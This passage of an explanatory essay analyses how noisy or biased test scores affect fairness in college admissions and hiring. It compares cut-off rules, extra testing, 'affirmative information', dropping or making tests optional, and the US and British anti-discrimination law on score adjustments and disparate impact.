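The best estimate puts B's cut-off 4 points above A's. As the college moves away from that arrangement, the loss grows faster than the change in the cut-offs, because the college swaps more people and each swap loses more ability. A single cut-off loses 0.12 points. Equal acceptance rates require a cut-off for B that is 4 points below A's, twice as far from the best arrangement, and the loss is about 0.5 points. Larger differences between the schools also increase the loss. If ability averaged 55 at A and 45 at B, a single cut-off would lose about half a point.

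### Ignoring the school

A college that ignores which school applicants attended makes the same decision for applicants with equal scores, but it doesn't correct any bias in those scores. If the bias favours school A by 4 points, the college accepts the same people as it would using the best estimate.

With an 8-point bias for A, an applicant with an ability of 70 is twice as likely to get in from A as from B, the least equal result in the table. A single cut-off on corrected scores would give equally able applicants from both groups the same chance, and the admitted students would be about as able on average. A college that watches only the quality of its students would therefore hardly notice the difference between the two rules.

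### A second exam for everybody

If every applicant takes a second exam that is as noisy as the first, and the noise in the two is independent, averaging the scores halves the noise variance. The cut-offs based on the best estimate are then 2 points apart instead of 4. The largest gap in the chance of selection between equally able applicants falls from 16 percentage points to 11.

A second exam raises the accepted students' average ability by 1.9 points, about sixteen times what the college gains from knowing applicants' schools. If the college then ignores that knowledge and uses one cut-off on the corrected average, equally able applicants have equal chances, and the accepted students' average ability falls by less than 0.05 points. Testing everybody twice costs money, though a college could save some by retesting only applicants near the cut-off.

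### More tests for the group with noisier scores

One cut-off doesn't give equally able candidates equal chances if one group's scores are noisier. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studies employers who can choose how many tests to give. In its simplest model, candidates are either skilled or unskilled, and both groups contain the same share of skilled people. Each test gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, which is higher for one group.

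Cohen and her co-authors prove that if everyone takes the same number of tests and needs the same number of passes, the employer more often rejects skilled candidates and hires unskilled ones in the group whose tests are noisier. Suppose candidates take three tests and need to pass two. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, the employer rejects about 3% of skilled candidates and hires about 3% of unskilled ones. If each test is wrong 30% of the time, both figures are about 22%. More of the people hired from the noisier group then fail at work, and they warn that employers may wrongly conclude that the group is less skilled.

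With normally distributed scores, the remedy is to make the number of tests each group takes proportional to its noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 for A and 10 for B, applicants from B need four exams for every one taken by applicants from A. Their average scores are then equally precise, and if the schools have equal average ability, equally able applicants have equal chances. The college pays for the extra exams, and B's applicants have to take them.

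An employer can use fewer tests by giving them one at a time. Cohen and colleagues consider an employer who rejects a candidate as soon as she seems less likely to be skilled than a new candidate, and hires her once she is very likely to be skilled. This hurts skilled people from the group whose test results are noisier, because they more often fail the first test and are rejected without another. If the test is wrong 10% of the time for one group and 20% for the other, and the hiring standard is strict, the employer wrongly rejects about 11% of skilled candidates from the first group and 25% from the second.

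The paper proposes that the employer be more patient with the noisier group, and gives a formula for how far a candidate's chance of being skilled may fall before the employer rejects her. The formula is approximate because each test result moves that chance by a fixed step. If half of all candidates are skilled, the formula lowers the limit for the noisier group from 50% to 25% in this example. But a single failed test lowers the chance for a candidate from that group to 20%, so the employer would still reject her. If the employer forgave one more failure, wrongful rejections in that group would fall from 25% to about 6%, well below the other group's 11%.

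### Better information about the group with the lower average

Extra information can also offset a difference in average ability. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Lazar Reich (2021) considers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays. She proves that if predictions are imperfect, a lender can approve good borrowers from the lower-average group at least as often as good borrowers from the other group only under one of two conditions. Either the lower-average group gets a larger share of the approvals than its share of the good borrowers, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for that group. She calls deliberately seeking greater accuracy "affirmative information".

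The college could try this by giving a second exam only to applicants from B. If it keeps its bar at 60, it accepts about 43% of B's applicants with an ability above 60, up from 25%, and 41% of A's, as before. The two groups of good applicants now do about equally well, but applicants of the same ability still have different chances. An applicant with an ability of 70 has a 71% chance of being accepted from B and a 58% chance from A, so able applicants from A are now the ones with reason to complain.

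Lazar Reich tested the idea on a US Census survey. She used people's answers to predict whether they would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, in 2016. About 93% of people with some education beyond high school had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. Wherever she put the cut-off, a model that used only assets, debts and monthly income approved a smaller share of the less educated people who went on to pay than of the more educated people who did. Leaving out education did not help, because the financial data reflected much of the difference between the groups.

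She then compared two remedies. Affirmative action lowered the cut-off for less educated people until good payers in both groups had the same chance of approval. Affirmative information kept one cut-off but gave the model many more facts about less educated people, such as their food security, family structure and use of social programmes. The mean squared error of the model's predictions for this group fell from 0.098 to 0.092.

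At every cut-off, a larger share of the approved people repaid under affirmative information. Affirmative action did more for less educated good payers before the lender adjusted its cut-offs. But a lender forced to use a lower cut-off for part of the population has a reason to raise its cut-offs overall. When Lazar Reich simulated this response, affirmative action raised approvals only modestly for less educated good payers and reduced them for more educated ones. Affirmative information left the more educated group's approvals almost unchanged, and it did more than affirmative action for the less educated group unless bad loans cost the lender little.

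The loans are simulated, and paying household bills stands in for repaying a lender. The simulation also treats the extra facts as free. Real applicants might object to telling a bank whether they had enough to eat, particularly if the bank asked only people without a college education. The method works best when the lender is selective. When a lender approves nearly everyone, better information can move more people below the cut-off than above it.

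### Dropping the exam

Many American colleges have instead stopped requiring admissions tests. Garg and colleagues analyse this choice with their model of a selective college, in which the groups are equally able and differ only in noise and in access to the test.

If everybody can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students accepted from each group. The effect on group B's share of the places depends on the rest of the application. Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in A's school grades, 10 in B's grades, and 10 in everyone's test scores. A college with places for 10% of applicants gives B about 44% of those places if it uses both grades and the test, and 37% if it uses grades alone. Dropping the test also lowers the average ability of its students from 65.2 to 64.2. B loses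 places because its grades are less precise than A's, so the college relied more on the test to identify B's strong applicants, even though the test was equally precise for both groups.

Giving B a larger share of the places doesn't guarantee better treatment of its best applicants either. Garg and his co-authors prove that, above some level of ability, dropping a test that everyone can take always widens the gap in chances of selection between equally able people from the two groups.

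The argument for dropping the test is that some people can't take it. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate by Joshua Hyman that for every ten poor students who earn a college-ready score on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither. A college that requires the test can't consider these students. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the requirement raises B's share of the places only if the proportion of B's students with access to the test is below a certain threshold. In the example, when all of A's students have access, the threshold is about 74%. A similar threshold determines whether the students accepted from each group are more able than before.

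They also ran simulations based on students who entered the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997, using later college grades as a proxy for ability. Group A came from high schools with richer pupils and group B from those with poorer ones. Class rank was noisier for B than for A, but the test was slightly less noisy. Each simulation had 10,000 applicants, half from each group, and 1,000 places. Everyone in A could take the test, but only 40% of B took it. In one version this 40% was chosen at random, and in the other it was made up of the students whose chance of admission justified the cost of the test.

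| Other information the college has | Who in B takes the test | Average later grade, test required | Average later grade, no test | B's share, test required | B's share, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | Those with most to gain | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |
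| First-year college grades | Those with most to gain | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |

Dropping the test raises both the ability of admitted students and group B's share of places when the college has good alternative evidence and access to the test is random. It lowers both when the people who skip the test had little chance of admission anyway, though only slightly if the alternative evidence is good. When that evidence is class rank and access is random, the college must choose between abler students and a larger share for B.

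The simulations don't show which case a real college faces. Over 99.9% of the university's actual applicants had test scores, so the 40% comes from other sources, mainly figures on who takes the SAT in California. The data also include only applicants who had been admitted, partly because of their scores.

A college's best policy can depend on its competitors. In another simulation with two colleges and an expensive test, the more popular college does best to require the test if its rival does, and to drop it otherwise. The rival always gains by dropping it, so both drop it, even though the more popular college would have abler students if both required it.

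### Letting applicants decide

During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 500 American colleges and university systems made test scores optional and promised not to penalise applicants who didn't send them. In *Test-optional Policies*, Liu and Garg (2021) ask whether a college can keep this promise and still use the scores it receives.

A college can't use test scores and still treat applicants who had no access to the test equally if it doesn't know who had access. Applicants with low scores withhold them and look the same as applicants who never had the chance to take the test. A college that makes the best estimate allows for this, so it expects less of everyone without a score, including people who had no access. If it instead promised applicants without scores the same distribution of estimates as applicants with scores and otherwise identical records, more low scorers would withhold theirs.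 This would continue until the scores played no role.

If the college does know who had access to the test, applicants who had access instead have an incentive to report their scores. Not reporting a score suggests that it is low, so those with the highest withheld scores gain by revealing them. Those with the next highest then gain by doing the same, until everyone who had access reports.

People without access to the test still have less evidence in their files, so fewer of them get very high estimates. Liu and Garg propose that the college draw a random score for each of them from the scores that people with the same grades and references tend to get. If 30% of those scores are high enough for admission, the applicant has a 30% chance of getting in. This equalises the chances of people with the same record, whether or not they could take the test. But the randomness makes the college's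 estimates less accurate. A brilliant applicant without access also gets only the average chance for her record, while an equally brilliant one with access can show her ability on the test.

Colleges rarely know which applicants had access to the test. Liu and Garg suggest asking applicants to attest to whether they did, or checking how many pupils at the same school took it.

### What the law allows

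A college is generally free to treat applicants from two schools differently. The law restricts these options mainly when the groups are defined by a trait such as race or sex, and American law sets different restrictions for hiring and for college admissions.

Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to change employment test results or set different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end race norming, in which government employment offices converted a job applicant's test score to a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. A committee of the National Academies had recommended continuing to use score adjustments in job referrals.

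For these groups, the section prohibits both the separate cut-offs that follow from the best estimate and those that would equalize acceptance rates. It also prohibits subtracting a bias from one group's scores, even if the employer has measured that bias, since its wording makes no such exception. An employer can still rewrite the biased questions, test everybody twice or use one cut-off. Giving extra tests to only one race would not alter anyone's score, but it would probably violate the older ban in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on treating people differently because of their race.

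Section 106 doesn't cover college admissions. The main limit there is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. After the ruling, a college can't set different cut-offs by race, and the ruling's reasoning also appears to exclude both corrections for racial bias and estimates based on racial averages. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, provided they judge her as an individual.

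The ruling doesn't stop a college from considering which school an applicant attended. Texas, for example, adopted a rule in the late 1990s guaranteeing places at its public universities to pupils near the top of their own high school's class, which in effect gives every school its own cut-off. But the Justice Department now considers even a race-neutral rule to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026).

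Disparate-impact law, by contrast, can restrict an employer who gives everyone the same test and the same cut-off. Under Title VII, a claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that has less effect on the group and that the employer refuses to adopt. Federal guidelines from 1978, reproduced in the government's online code of regulations, treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

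Regulators have traditionally looked for a disparity in hiring by checking whether one group's acceptance rate is below four fifths of another's. In the college example, B's rate is 35% of A's under the best estimate, 60% under one cut-off on corrected scores, and 48% with a perfect exam. An employer with any of these ratios between two races would fail the check. The perfect exam gives equally able candidates equal chances, yet it fails by more than one cut-off on the noisy exam's corrected scores does. The four-fifths rule compares groups' overall acceptance rates, so an employer can't use it to tell whether equally able people have equal chances.

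An employer who sees such a disparity can't simply throw out the results. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the scores from a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the scores was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used them. An employer who doubts a test is therefore safer changing it before anyone takes it.

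The federal government has largely withdrawn from regulating disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop enforcing the rules against it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office considers aptitude tests and SAT scores "presumptively job-related" and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

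Employers still face some risk. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law. But a college that uses one cut-off on a biased exam, with no intention to discriminate, now faces little risk under federal civil rights law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers institutions with federal funding, so enforcement was left to federal agencies. The Education Department gave up that enforcement in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

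Britain's Equality Act 2010 restricts both group-specific scoring and common cut-offs. An employer that marks an applicant down because of the average for her race discriminates directly, even if the average is accurate. Adding points to one race's scores to correct a bias would probably be direct discrimination against applicants of other races. A common cut-off that puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage is also unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". That would be hard to show if the employer knew that its test understated one group's ability and could have bought a better one.
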